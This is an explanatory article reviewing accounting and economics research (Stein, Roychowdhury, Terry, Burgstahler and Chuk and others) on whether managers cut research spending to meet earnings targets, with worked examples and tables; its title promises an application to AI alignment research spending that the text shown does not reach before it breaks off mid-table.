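# Do managers cut research and other hidden investment to meet earnings targets? The evidence, and how far it applies to AI alignment research

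## Why would cutting research help a company meet an earnings target?

Managerial myopia, or short-termism, means sacrificing a company's long-run value for higher profit now. Research and development is the usual example, because a company pays for it this year and sees any benefit years later. A manager who is heading for slightly less profit than investors expect can make up the difference by spending less on research. Economists and accounting researchers have spent decades studying whether managers do this and how much it harms their firms. The same question now applies to AI developers' spending on alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers also pay for this research long before anyone can tell what it achieved.

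### The targets

Listed companies in the United States publish their profit every quarter, usually as earnings per share (EPS), which is profit after tax divided by the number of shares. Investors then compare the figure with an earnings target, a profit they expected the company to reach. One target is the company's EPS in the same quarter a year earlier. Another is the consensus forecast, which is the mean or median of analysts' published forecasts for the company. The simplest is zero, the line between a loss and a profit.

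Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives at public companies how important each earnings target was. The executives most often rated earnings from the same quarter last year as important (85.1%), followed by analysts' consensus forecast (73.5%) and reporting any profit (65.2%). The researchers had expected the consensus forecast to rank first. Among companies that many analysts follow, the difference between the top two targets was not statistically significant.

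The executives whom Graham and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons why EPS matters so much. Investors want a simple measure that they can compare across companies, and the press covers EPS more than any other measure. Analysts judge a company's progress by whether it hits the consensus EPS forecast, and their employers can evaluate them on how accurate their forecasts were.

### How research and machines reach the accounts

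In 1974 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, issued Statement No. 2, which requires companies to subtract research and development costs from profit in the period in which they incur them. Accountants call this expensing. *Research and development* (2025), a guide from the accounting firm KPMG, describes the rule as largely unchanged since then, though it leaves out some software costs. Companies had more choice before 1974. In a study of 182 companies' accounts, Nix found 21 that disclosed switching to expensing because of the new standard. The usual defence of the rule is that nobody can reliably measure, at the time of spending, what a research project will be worth. The board also told companies to disclose how much research cost they had charged to earnings each year, as Kaplan and Sandino (2001) point out in *Accounting for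 Computer Software Development Costs*.

When a company buys a machine, by contrast, it records the machine as an asset and subtracts the cost from profit gradually over the machine's useful life, a charge called depreciation. Even if the company pays for the machine on the same day as it pays its researchers, most of the machine's cost reduces the profits of later years.

Laboratory equipment can be treated either way. KPMG explains that if the equipment has an alternative future use, the company records it as an asset and charges the depreciation to research expense. If it can be used for only one research project, the company deducts the whole price from profit at once.

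Many companies outside the United States follow the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004) separates research from development. Companies expense research, the search for new knowledge, as American firms do. They record spending on development, which turns that knowledge into a design for a product or process, as an asset once they can demonstrate that the project is technically feasible, that its result will probably bring in money, and that they intend to finish it, have the resources to do so, can use or sell the result, and can measure the cost reliably.

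In an example from the standard, a company spends 1,000 in a year on a new production process but cannot show until 1 December that the process meets the conditions. It subtracts the 900 it spent before that date from profit and records the remaining 100 as an asset. It may not later reclassify the 900 as an asset. Under these rules, a manager would gain little current profit by cancelling development that already qualifies, but cutting early research would raise current profit just as it does under American rules.

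Companies also expense other long-term spending besides research. The IASB standard treats staff training and advertising the same way, and American firms also subtract advertising and most overheads immediately. All of these are discretionary spending, meaning costs that a manager can cut at short notice without stopping current sales.

### A two-cent gap

Suppose a company has 100 million shares and pays tax at 20%. Analysts expect earnings per share (EPS) of $1.00 for the year, but the finance department forecasts $0.98. The two-cent shortfall amounts to $2 million of profit after tax. To make that up, the company needs an extra $2.5 million of profit before tax, because a fifth of it will go in tax.

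The company could cut $2.5 million from research, or it could cancel an order for a $2.5 million machine that would have lasted ten years. The company would have spread the machine's cost evenly over those ten years, with a full year's charge in the first.

| Effect on this year's accounts | Cut $2.5 million of research | Cancel a $2.5 million machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost avoided | $2,500,000 | $250,000 |
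| Extra tax | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra profit after tax | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra EPS | 2 cents | 0.2 cents |

Both decisions save the same cash, but only the research cut gets the company to $1.00. To reach $1.00 by canceling machines instead, the managers would have to cancel $25 million of them. If the target were for a single quarter, they would have to cancel $100 million, because only a quarter of the annual depreciation would count.

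The cut can also be small. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023), research spending averages around 60% of profit across a sample of US public companies. At that ratio, the company in the example would have a research budget of about $59 million, and a $2.5 million cut would be roughly 4% of it. The cut doesn't have to involve laying off scientists. About 40% of what American companies spent on in-house research in 2008 went on materials, specialised equipment and facilities, according to government survey figures that Terry cites, and a manager can cut supplies much faster than staff.

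The cut makes the following year harder, because the company then has to match the $1.00 it reported for the same period. If the managers restore the research budget, they start two cents behind. If they leave it where it is, earnings will sooner or later suffer from the loss of the benefits the old projects would have brought.

### Real cuts, accounting changes and poor projects

Cutting research is a form of real earnings management, in which managers change what the firm does in order to change the profit it reports. In accrual earnings management, they instead change accounting estimates or timing and leave operations alone. For instance, a company that sells on credit has to estimate how many customers will never pay. Lowering that estimate by $2.5 million raises EPS by the same two cents without cutting any research. The international rules on development give managers another way to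 do this. If the managers in the standard's worked case had judged the process ready on 1 November, any spending that month would also not have been deducted from the year's profit, with no change to the research itself.

The executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues tended to prefer cutting spending to adjusting the accounts, even though accounting adjustments do no direct harm to the business. This may be because the fraud at the energy company Enron had made even legal adjustments look bad.

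Whether a real cut does harm depends on the project. Suppose two projects each cost $2.5 million this year, ignoring tax, and their expected future returns are worth $3.5 million and $1.5 million in today's money. Cancelling either one raises this year's profit by $2.5 million, so the two decisions look identical in the accounts. But cancelling the first is a myopic cut that makes the company $1 million poorer in the long run, while cancelling the second is good management and makes it $1 million richer. Managers may need pressure to make the second kind of cut, because running a large research operation brings prestige. Terry builds a model in which boards impose profit targets for that reason.

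### Why managers might cut even when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can have reason to cut good investments to raise current earnings even when investors are not fooled. Many economists in the 1980s had thought otherwise. They argued that investors know managers can inflate earnings and so cannot be systematically fooled, which means that a manager who wants a high share price will leave good projects alone. In Stein's model, investors use current earnings to estimate a firm's future profitability. Managers can raise current earnings by giving up investments that would have returned more than the firm's cost of capital, which amounts to borrowing from next year's profit at a bad interest rate. Investors cannot see this borrowing, but they correctly guess the usual amount and subtract it from earnings. A manager who stops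 inflating earnings therefore makes her firm look weaker than it is, because investors still subtract the usual amount. If they stopped, she would have every reason to start inflating earnings again. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides would be better off without the inflated earnings but neither can bring that about alone.

The model also yields a formula for how far the cuts go. Managers keep borrowing from next year until

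c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ / r]

Here c′(b) is the profit that the firm loses next year for the last dollar it moves into this year, and r is the discount rate on its shares. π is the fraction of their own shares that managers sell at the current price, though it can also stand for the chance of a takeover. α₀ is the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones. If π is zero, managers keep every project that returns more than r, as they should. If r is 10%, π is 2% and α₀ is one half, the right-hand side is about 1.23, so managers turn down anything that returns less than about 23%, including projects returning between 10% and 23% that would have made the firm richer. The problem shrinks as α₀ falls, and Stein expected it to be milder at a young biotechnology company, where investors can learn little about the future from current profit, than at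 a mature business.

Stein's model applies to investment that outsiders cannot see. His examples are extra staff to look after clients, and low prices that a firm charges for a while to win customers who will stay. Outsiders can see a new factory, but research is only partly visible. American companies report the total, so an investor can notice that it fell by $2.5 million and adjust for it, but she cannot easily tell whether the money came out of the best project or the worst. If Stein is right, managers are least likely to cut the spending that is easiest to measure, so studies that rely on reported research totals could miss much of the damage. Depreciation and visibility both give managers a reason to spare the factory, so if research falls while factory spending holds steady, we cannot tell which of the two was responsible.

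The model also contains no target. Every extra cent of earnings raises the share price by the same amount, including the cent that takes a company from $0.99 to $1.00, so the model doesn't explain why that cent would matter so much. One possible explanation, which Graham and colleagues draw from their interviews, is that investors assume almost any company can find a spare cent or two, and conclude that a company that can't must be hiding a problem. Another comes from Terry's model, in which boards penalize the manager for any miss, however small.

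### What the evidence has to show

To establish that managers made short-sighted cuts, a researcher has to show that the cuts happened, that the earnings target caused them, and that they reduced the firm's long-run value.

The cut is the easiest of these to establish, though reported research could also fall because a company relabeled its costs. Moving a scientist's salary from research to general overheads would make research look smaller, but it wouldn't raise profit, because the company subtracts both kinds of cost from current profit. Terry argues that most research costs are hard to relabel in any way that keeps them out of current profit. He also looks at patents, which give an outside check on whether companies did less research.

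It is harder to show that the target caused the cut. A company whose sales are collapsing may cut research and miss its forecast without the target having influenced the cut. Many studies therefore compare companies that land just above a target with companies that land just below it. But managers can partly control which side they land on, so the two groups may already differ in other ways. Terry therefore treats a gap in research at the target in his own estimates as a way to detect manipulation, not as the effect of meeting the target.

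The change in a company's share price when it announces an investment cannot show whether managers are sacrificing long-run value. Earlier researchers had found that prices tend to rise on such announcements, and the economist Michael Jensen concluded that managers who care about the share price have no motive to hold investment back. Stein showed that this does not follow, because if managers approve only projects that meet an excessively high standard, each approval is very good news and the price should rise even more. The damage would show up in the projects that managers turned down, which companies do not announce.

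## Do firms that narrowly meet their targets spend less on research?

In several large samples of US companies, firms that narrowly meet their earnings targets do spend less on research on average, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which companies they are compared with. Most companies that cut research in a given year have ordinary reasons for it, so researchers had to identify those for which a cut could make the difference between meeting and missing an earnings target.

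### Firms whose research budget could decide the result

In *The Effect of Concern about Reported Income on Discretionary Spending Decisions*, Baber, Fairfield and Haggard (1991) used companies' income before subtracting research spending to identify those where a normal research budget would push income below zero or below last year's figure. These companies spent less on research than others did.

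In a hypothetical example, three companies each earned $10 million last year after spending $5 million on research. This year, ignoring tax, they expect to earn $17 million, $13 million and $8 million before research spending. The company with $17 million can spend $5 million on research again and still beat last year's earnings. The one with $13 million can match them only if it cuts research to $3 million. The one with $8 million will fall short even if it spends nothing on research. If companies cut research because business is bad, the company with $8 million should cut the most, but if they cut it to match last year's earnings, the largest cut should come from the company with $13 million.

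Perry and Grinaker (1994), in *Earnings expectations and discretionary research and development spending*, used analysts' forecasts as the target. After allowing for each company's financial condition and investment opportunities, they found that research spending fell below its expected level when earnings fell below the forecast. The relationship was roughly a straight line, so companies that missed by more also cut more. This is hard to attribute to the target, because a company far below the forecast cannot reach it by cutting research. Managers who trim research whenever money is tight would produce the same pattern. To isolate the target's effect, later researchers looked for unusual research spending among companies whose earnings were very close to the target.

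### Working out what a company would normally spend

Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, compared companies that had barely made a profit with other companies. Because a drug company and a steel company have very different budgets, he estimated a normal level of discretionary spending for each company and studied the departures from it. He counted research, advertising, and selling, general and administrative costs as discretionary. The last category often includes staff training, maintenance and travel.

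For every industry in every year, as long as he had at least 15 companies, Roychowdhury fitted this equation:

DISEXPₜ / Aₜ₋₁ = a₀ + a₁(1 / Aₜ₋₁) + b(Sₜ₋₁ / Aₜ₋₁) + εₜ

DISEXPₜ is the company's discretionary spending this year, Aₜ₋₁ is its total assets at the end of last year, and Sₜ₋₁ is its sales last year. Dividing by assets puts large and small companies on the same scale. If we multiply the equation through by assets, normal spending is a₀ for each dollar of assets, plus a fixed amount a₁ that is the same for every company in the industry, plus b for each dollar of last year's sales. The residual, εₜ, is the part of the company's spending that these three terms do not account for, which Roychowdhury calls abnormal spending.

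Suppose that in one industry a₀ is 0.15, a₁ is $3 million and b is 0.16, which is close to the averages he found. A company started the year with $500 million of assets, after selling $600 million of goods the year before. Its normal spending is:

- 0.15 × $500 million = $75 million for its assets
- $3 million as the fixed amount
- 0.16 × $600 million = $96 million for its sales

That makes $174 million. If the company actually spent $160 million, its abnormal spending is −$14 million, or −2.8% of its assets.

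Roychowdhury used last year's sales because managers can also inflate this year's. Suppose the company had offered discounts in December that brought in an extra $50 million of sales. If the equation used this year's sales, the company's estimated normal spending would rise by $8 million, and it would seem to have cut spending by $8 million when it hadn't.

"Abnormal" here only means different from what companies of similar size and sales in the same industry spend. On average, the equation explained 38% of the variation in spending within an industry and year. Most of the rest presumably comes from ordinary differences between businesses, so a single company's residual is very weak evidence on its own. The method relies on these differences cancelling out when averaged over many companies.

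### Companies that barely made a profit

Roychowdhury studied 21,758 firm-years (one company in one year) from 1987 to 2001, covering 4,252 companies outside banking and regulated industries. In 503 of these firm-years, profit was at least zero but less than 0.5% of the company's assets at the start of the year. A company with $500 million of assets would be in this group if it broke even or made a profit of less than $2.5 million. Roychowdhury treated these firm-years as suspect because a small cut in spending could have kept the companies from reporting a loss.

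After Roychowdhury allowed for size, profit and the ratio of market value to book value, abnormal spending was lower in the suspect firm-years than in the rest of the sample by 5.91% of assets. That gap is large, since the median company spent the equivalent of 37% of its assets on these items. But the rest of the sample includes companies with very large profits or losses. When he compared the suspects only with companies whose profit or loss was within 7.5% of assets, the gap shrank to 1.78% of assets. For a company with $500 million of assets, this reduces the gap from about $30 million to about $9 million.

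The smaller estimate comes from the fairer comparison, though it may be too low because some of the neighbouring companies had probably cut spending as well. Low spending also wasn't confined to companies that reached the target. Companies that had lost between 0.5% and 1% of their assets spent significantly less than the others near zero, and so did those that had lost between 2.5% and 3%. Some of them may have cut spending to reach the target and still missed it.

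The evidence is weaker for research alone. Roychowdhury ran the same test on abnormal research spending and found a gap of 0.82% of assets against the full sample, about a seventh of the gap for all discretionary spending. The gap was a little under two standard errors from zero, so it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Most of the lower spending he detected was on overheads and advertising.

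Roychowdhury also tried analysts' forecasts as the target, using the 1,352 firm-years in which a company beat the forecast by exactly one cent per share. He matched each firm-year with the one in the same industry whose profit was closest. Abnormal discretionary spending was lower by 1.66% of assets in the firm-years that just beat the forecast. This test used the final forecasts before the earnings announcement, which analysts often revise after the financial year has ended, when it is too late to cut spending. When he used forecasts available to managers before the year ended, the result was barely significant even at the looser 10% level. He suggests that managers aim for where they expect the final forecast to settle.

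Gunny (2010), in *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance*, examined research cuts separately from cuts in selling and administrative costs. Both were more common among companies that had just reached zero profit or just matched last year's earnings. These companies were also more likely to make more goods than they needed, which spreads fixed costs over more units. Her separate result for research partly addresses a limitation of Roychowdhury's measure, which combines research with other costs. But Gunny also found that these companies performed better afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with simple short-sightedness.

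### More companies just meet forecasts than just miss them

More companies report profits slightly above forecasts than slightly below them. If profits landed around forecasts by luck, the two groups would be about the same size. The table shows where profits landed in 16,575 firm-years from 2003 to 2018, using figures from Terry's (2023) *Supplement to "The Macro Impact of Short-Termism"*. Each forecast is the median of those analysts made about a year before the company announced its earnings.

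| Profit compared with the forecast | Share of firm-years |
|---|---|
| More than 10% below | 30.9% |
| 5% to 10% below | 5.8% |
| Up to 5% below | 8.5% |
| Equal, or up to 5% above | 15.7% |
| 5% to 10% above | 9.9% |
| More than 10% above | 29.1% |

Accounting researchers call this pattern bunching. Among companies with earnings within 10% of the forecast, about 1.8 met it for every one that missed. That is a fairly wide range, from about $0.90 to $1.11 for a forecast of $1.00 per share. Within 5%, the ratio was slightly higher, at 1.84.

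Accounting researchers had known since the 1990s that the number of companies jumps at zero profit, and Roychowdhury chose his suspect group for that reason. Some researchers dispute that the jump is deliberate. Even if it is, it doesn't show how companies meet their targets, because a company can raise its profit above zero by cutting research or by changing an accounting estimate. To find out whether companies cut research, we have to compare what those on each side of zero spent on it.

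### The gap in research growth at the forecast

Terry made this comparison with 10,664 firm-years from 1,685 mostly large companies between 1990 and 2018. The median company had assets of $1.9 billion and spent $56 million a year on research. Together, the companies did about half of all American research and development in 2018. Terry again used forecasts from about a year before the announcement. Managers know these forecasts while most of the year's budget is still unspent, which avoids the timing problem in Roychowdhury's test.

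Terry used a regression discontinuity, a method that estimates the jump in an outcome between cases just below and just above a cut-off. He fitted one straight line to the companies that missed their forecast and another to those that met it, giving more weight to companies close to the forecast:

Xⱼₜ = α + β·feⱼₜ + γ·feⱼₜ·I(feⱼₜ ≥ 0) + δ·I(feⱼₜ ≥ 0) + εⱼₜ

Xⱼₜ is the growth in research spending at company j in year t. The forecast error, feⱼₜ, is the company's actual profit minus the forecast, as a share of its assets. I equals one if the company met the forecast and zero if it missed, and εⱼₜ is again the residual. For a company that missed, the two terms containing I are zero, which leaves a line with slope β that reaches the height α where the forecast error is zero. For a company that met the forecast, the line has slope β + γ and starts at the height α + δ. So δ is the gap between the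 two lines where the forecast error is zero.

If research growth was one percentage point above its usual rate at companies that just missed their targets, and 3.4 points below it at companies that just met them, δ would be −4.4. A gradual relationship like the one Perry and Grinaker found would appear in the slopes and leave δ at zero. Terry also subtracted each company's average growth and then the average for the year, so companies that always expand quickly, or years in which everyone cuts back, cannot create the step by themselves.

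He ran the same regression for overheads and for spending on plants and equipment:

| Growth in | Step at the forecast, in percentage points | Standard error | Step as a share of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | −4.4 | 1.55 | 17.5% |
| Selling, general and administrative costs | −3.5 | 1.01 | 23.9% |
| Capital spending | −2.0 | 1.53 | 4.6% |

Given the standard error, the true step in research spending plausibly lies between about −7.5 and −1.4 points. The range for capital spending is about −5 to +1, so Terry could not distinguish that step from zero. He measured capital spending relative to the equipment a company already owns, so its points are hard to compare with those in the other two rows. The last column is easier to compare because it shows each step relative to the normal variation in that kind of spending. On that scale, the step in research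 is nearly four times as large as the step in capital spending.

For a company with the median research budget, 4.4 points of growth comes to about $2.5 million. The median profit in the sample was $96 million, so after tax at 20% the saving would lift profit by roughly 2%, or two cents on a forecast of $1.00. A saving that small can matter only to a company already very close to its target. The same calculation for selling and administrative costs gives about $12.6 million, so savings there probably contribute more to reaching the target than savings on research.

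The step is also an average over every company that just met its forecast, including those that would have met it anyway. If a quarter of them had cut research and the rest had changed nothing, those that cut would have lowered their research growth by almost 18 points. Companies that cut research but still missed are counted among those that missed, which makes the step look smaller. For that reason, Terry warns against adding up the steps to measure the total effect of pressure on research.

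### Why sparing the machines points to profit

A company that is short of cash or has poor prospects has reason to put off both research and buying machines. For a company that is only short of profit, cancelling a machine does little to raise profit, as the two-cent example showed. Terry found clear steps in the two kinds of spending that companies deduct at once but none in the kind they deduct gradually, as we would expect if managers were cutting spending to raise profit.

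The missing step in capital spending is weak evidence that managers don't cut it, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall. Investors can see the research total in the accounts and managers still seem to cut it, which counts against the explanation from Stein's model that managers spare factories because investors can see them.

Terry's estimate of the step has changed as he has revised his work. An earlier version, which he described in 2014, used data from 1982 to 2010 and mid-year forecasts. In that version, research growth was about 2.5 points lower at companies that had just met their forecasts, and there was again no step in spending on physical assets. The pattern was the same after he changed the data and the forecast date. Given the standard error of 1.55, the two estimates do not really conflict, but 4.4 is best treated as a rough figure.

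### Fewer patents in the following years

To check whether the work itself had shrunk, and not only the costs labelled as research, Terry looked at patents in the 3,646 firm-years with patent records. The table shows how much patent growth over one to four years changes at the point where earnings meet the forecast, with standard errors in brackets. Terry measured patents' market value from share price movements and counted citations from other patents.

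| Measure of patenting | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents, % | −8.8 (3.7) | −10.8 (5.0) | −6.9 (6.2) | −23.0 (7.2) |
| Market value, % of assets | −4.3 (1.8) | −6.6 (2.3) | −4.9 (2.6) | −5.6 (3.4) |
| Citation-weighted, relative to assets | −0.35 (0.36) | −0.81 (0.49) | −0.86 (0.49) | −1.15 (0.61) |

Terry's main results use the four-year column, where companies that had just met their forecasts had 23% lower growth in patents. All twelve estimates are negative, which makes it less likely that companies had merely relabeled their research spending. But four of the estimates are less than 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the period used. At three years it is only 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

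The 23% drop in patents is also much larger than we would expect from a 4.4% cut in research. Terry estimated that 10% more research leads to about 4% more innovation, so the cut should reduce patents by less than 2%. Perhaps managers cut the projects closest to a patent, or companies that just meet their forecasts differ in other ways that affect patenting. The drop in patents is useful as a check that some real work disappeared, but we can't use it to measure how much.

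### What happens to managers who narrowly miss

Managers have more reason to cut research to gain two cents if missing by two cents hurts them. Terry checked whether outcomes for chief executives and chief financial officers changed abruptly at the forecast, using 24,448 observations of individual executives. Their total pay was 3.6% higher when the company had just met its forecast than when it had just missed (standard error 1.67). For an executive on $5 million a year, that is about $180,000. The difference was about 7% in the earlier version of the paper.

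Executives at companies that had just missed their forecasts were also 2.8 percentage points more likely to leave in the following year than those at companies that had just met them (standard error 0.84). On average, 12.3% of executives in the sample left each year. This estimate is more precise than the one for pay. Losing a job also costs an executive far more than 3.6% of a year's pay, so it may be the stronger reason to avoid a miss.

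Share prices followed the same pattern. Terry reports that market-adjusted returns over the ten days around the earnings announcement were 4.4% higher for companies that narrowly met the forecast. He standardised the returns, so this probably means 4.4% of a standard deviation, and the rise in the share price itself would be much smaller than 4.4%. The earlier version of his paper put the difference at about two-thirds of a percent.

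Terry used forecasts made within about 100 days of the earnings announcement to study pay, departures and returns, but the difference in research spending between companies that narrowly met and narrowly missed their targets appears with forecasts made about a year before the announcement. Analysts can revise their forecasts during the year, so a company can easily beat one and miss the other. The executives who lost pay after a narrow miss were therefore not necessarily at the companies that had kept up their research. Terry's results show that managers tend to fare badly after narrow misses, which gives them a motive to cut research, but he did not follow individual managers to see whether a cut had saved their pay or their job.

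## Is the gap at the target proof of deliberate cuts?

The gap in research spending at the forecast is good evidence that some managers aim for the target. It is weaker evidence that they reach it by cutting research, and it cannot be used to measure how much research is lost to the pressure. Some of the objections below apply to every study that compares companies that narrowly hit a target with companies that narrowly missed it. Others mainly weaken the older work on companies that barely made a profit.

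### Companies partly choose which side they land on

A regression discontinuity normally measures the effect of a cut-off on the cases either side of it. If a university gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 70 in an exam, students who score 69 and 70 differ only by luck, so any later difference between them probably comes from the scholarship. That reasoning fails if a student with 69 can persuade an examiner to re-mark the paper. The students at 70 then include the most determined of those who first scored 69, who might have done better later even without the scholarship.

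The running variable is the number that decides which side of the line each case falls on, such as an exam score. In Terry's study it is the company's profit minus the forecast, and managers can change it, so he reads the jump in research growth only as a sign of manipulation. If managers cut research to meet the target, the cut caused the company to meet it, rather than the reverse.

Suppose 200 companies all plan to raise research spending by 5%, and 100 are heading for profits slightly below the forecast and 100 for profits slightly above it. Thirty of those below cut their research growth by 19 points, to −14%, and so reach the forecast. Average research growth is then about 0.6% among the 130 companies above the line and still 5% among the 70 below it. The difference is −4.4 points, the same as Terry's estimate. The 130 companies above and 70 below also give a ratio of 1.86 to 1, which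 is close to the ratio in his data.

Now suppose the thirty companies reached the forecast by changing an accounting estimate, and their research spending fell by 14% that year only because a large project had ended. The step and the bunching would be the same.

The second story requires a coincidence, though. The thirty companies must be having an unusually slow year for research and also be more likely than their neighbours to adjust their accounts. It isn't enough for them to be mature companies whose research always grows slowly, because Terry subtracts each company's average growth.

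Luck alone is an even less likely explanation. When a project ends early, the savings raise profit, and some companies will beat their forecasts that way unintentionally. But the size of such savings would not depend on how far a company was from its forecast. They would lift one company from ten cents short to eight cents short and another from three cents above to five cents above. Research growth would therefore change gradually with profit, and Terry's sloping lines would capture that. Across his whole sample, the correlation between research growth and the forecast error is only −0.02.

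Selection could also make the gap look smaller than the cuts behind it. In Terry's model, companies with strong businesses can more easily cut research to meet a target, so they are over-represented among those that just meet it. Strong companies in the model also do more research to begin with, which would hide part of the cut.

Another reason the size of the gap is a poor guide to pressure is that managers can only steer profit towards a target if they can predict roughly where it will land. In Terry's estimates, the random part of profit that managers can foresee varies about three times as much as the part they cannot. If they could foresee less, the gap would shrink even if boards punished misses just as hard.

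The comparison of executives' pay and departures has the same weakness. If more capable managers are better at reaching the forecast, boards may be paying them more and keeping them longer because of their ability rather than the extra cent.

### Did researchers create the bunching themselves?

Roychowdhury chose his suspect companies because the number of companies jumps at zero profit, with more reporting small profits than small losses. The accounting researchers Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that this gap came from the way researchers had prepared the data.

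The gap just below zero disappeared when Durtschi and Easton plotted earnings without dividing them by share price. Researchers had often divided earnings by market value to compare large and small companies, but investors tend to pay less for a company that loses money. If a company earns one cent per share and its shares cost $20, its scaled profit is 0.05%. If another loses one cent per share and its shares cost $2, its scaled loss is 0.5%. Dividing by price therefore puts small losses farther from zero than equally small profits, which can leave a gap just below zero. Requiring a share price also leaves some companies out of the sample.

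Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the gap was real and that Durtschi and Easton's new charts had hidden it by sorting earnings into bands $100,000 wide for companies of every size. Managers of a company worth $2 billion may be able to make up a $1 million shortfall, so the large companies that cross zero come from many bands and no single band looks empty. At a company worth $7.5 million, managers may be unable to make up even $100,000, so most companies in the band just below zero stay there. The smallest companies also supplied most of the observations near zero.

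Burgstahler and Chuk divided about 150,000 firm-years from 1990 to 2009 into four equal groups by market value and adjusted the width of the bands for each group.

| Group | Median market value | $100,000 as a share of that value | Band used by Burgstahler and Chuk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | $7.5 million | 1.33% | $20,000 |
| Second | $50.1 million | 0.20% | $100,000 |
| Third | $235.2 million | 0.04% | $500,000 |
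| Largest | $1,983.1 million | 0.005% | $2.5 million |

With these bands, the three larger groups each had a clear gap at zero. The smallest group had a spike just above zero, but that was also the peak of the distribution, and nobody knows how tall the peak should be. Burgstahler and Chuk called the evidence for that group inconclusive. They had not divided earnings by anything, so scaling could not have produced the gaps in the three larger groups.

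They also found jumps in the number of companies at multiples of ten cents in earnings per share. Of the ten multiples from $0.10 to $1.00, seven had significantly too few companies just below them and nine had significantly too many just above. The jump at $1.00 was especially strong. Differences between profitable and loss-making companies cannot explain it, because a company that reports $0.99 and one that reports $1.00 are both profitable.

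Other researchers have reached the same conclusion with different methods. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* used matched pairs of companies to avoid the sample selection problem. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* used a test that doesn't need bands. It found no gap at zero in the part of earnings that managers have little discretion over, which would be hard to explain if scaling caused the gap.

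Tax can still account for some of the bunching at zero. Suppose pre-tax results are spread evenly, with ten companies for every $1 million, and companies pay 20% tax on profits but get nothing back on losses. A pre-tax profit of $1.25 million becomes $1 million after tax, so the first $1 million above zero holds 12.5 companies, while the first $1 million below it holds ten, even if no manager has done anything to change the results. Tax doesn't cause this bunching at an analysts' forecast of $1.00 a share, because companies on both sides of the forecast pay tax.

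Burgstahler and Chuk make the stronger case on scaling, but the dispute matters little for Terry's results, because dividing the forecast error by assets, as he does, doesn't change whether a firm missed the forecast. Even if the bunching is real, it doesn't show how managers raised their earnings.

### The gap at zero has faded

*Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) found that the gap at zero vanished soon after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 and had not come back. The act tightened the rules on audits and internal controls after Enron and other accounting scandals. Burgstahler and Chuk point out that if scaling or sample selection had caused the gap, those effects would also have had to change in 2002, and Gilliam and colleagues found no such change.

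Their finding is some evidence against the claim that companies cut research to avoid reporting a loss. A stricter audit makes it harder to manipulate an accounting estimate, but it doesn't stop a manager from cancelling a project. If research cuts had been lifting many companies' earnings above zero, part of the gap should have remained. Perhaps changes to accounting estimates had produced most of the gap before 2002, or perhaps managers came to care less about small losses. Roychowdhury's data end in 2001, so his study can't help decide between these explanations.

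The act may not be why the gap closed. *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2022) considered the dotcom boom and a gradual decline as rival explanations. *Kinked accounting?* (2024) reports that companies avoid small losses in Europe but not in the United States, although the European Union adopted its own rules on audits and their oversight in 2006. If similar rules had different results, something else may have contributed to the American decline.

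*Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) examined American companies from 1980 to 2020 and found that the gap at zero persisted in quarterly earnings, which companies may publish without an audit. That fits the idea that audits had removed accounting manipulation from the annual figures. The paper also found that narrow misses of analysts' forecasts remained unusually rare after 2002, in both quarterly and annual earnings. In annual earnings, however, it found nothing unusual about the number of companies that narrowly beat the forecast, before or after the act. These results partly support Terry's choice of the forecast as the target, since he found bunching there in data from 2003 to 2018.

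### Is "abnormal" spending really abnormal?

Roychowdhury treated spending below his estimate of a company's normal level as a sign of manipulation. *Re-Examining Real Earnings Management to Avoid Losses*, a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, repeats his tests and reports that companies with small profits were no more likely to show signs of manipulation than companies in nearby earnings ranges. Consistent with this, Roychowdhury's own estimate fell sharply when he limited the comparison to companies with earnings near zero.

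The dissertation also shows that a company with abnormally low spending in one year tends to have it in other years too, whereas companies do not tend to stay in the small-profit group. If managers cut spending because a loss is likely, spending should recover when the risk passes. Spending that stays low whether or not profit is near zero looks more like a feature of the business that Roychowdhury's equation leaves out.

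Differences in strategy could produce the gap even if no company cut its spending. A young company may spend heavily on research and marketing to win customers from older rivals. Suppose an industry has equal numbers of young and old companies, each with $500 million of assets and the same sales. The young ones spend $200 million a year on research and overheads, and the old ones spend $148 million. The equation puts normal spending at the average, $174 million, so every old company appears to underspend by $26 million, or 5.2% of its assets. If seven in ten of the companies that barely made a profit are old, spending in that group averages 2.1% of assets below normal. This is larger than the 1.78% gap that Roychowdhury found among companies with profits near zero.

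*Measuring Real Activity Management* (Cohen, Pandit and colleagues, 2020) examined which common measures of abnormal spending give reliable tests in a wide range of settings. When nobody has manipulated anything, a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in about one case in twenty. If the model of normal spending leaves out a factor such as strategy, a test on a group of mostly old companies will raise false alarms far more often.

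There is also a purely statistical problem when researchers first estimate normal spending and then compare each company's difference from that estimate. The estimate includes the suspect companies, so part of their cut is treated as normal. In the next example, true normal spending is $50 million for companies with low sales and $100 million for those with high sales, and every suspect company has cut $10 million.

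| | Suspect companies | Other companies | Estimated norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sales | 8 spending $40 million | 2 spending $50 million | $42 million |
| High sales | 2 spending $90 million | 8 spending $100 million | $98 million |

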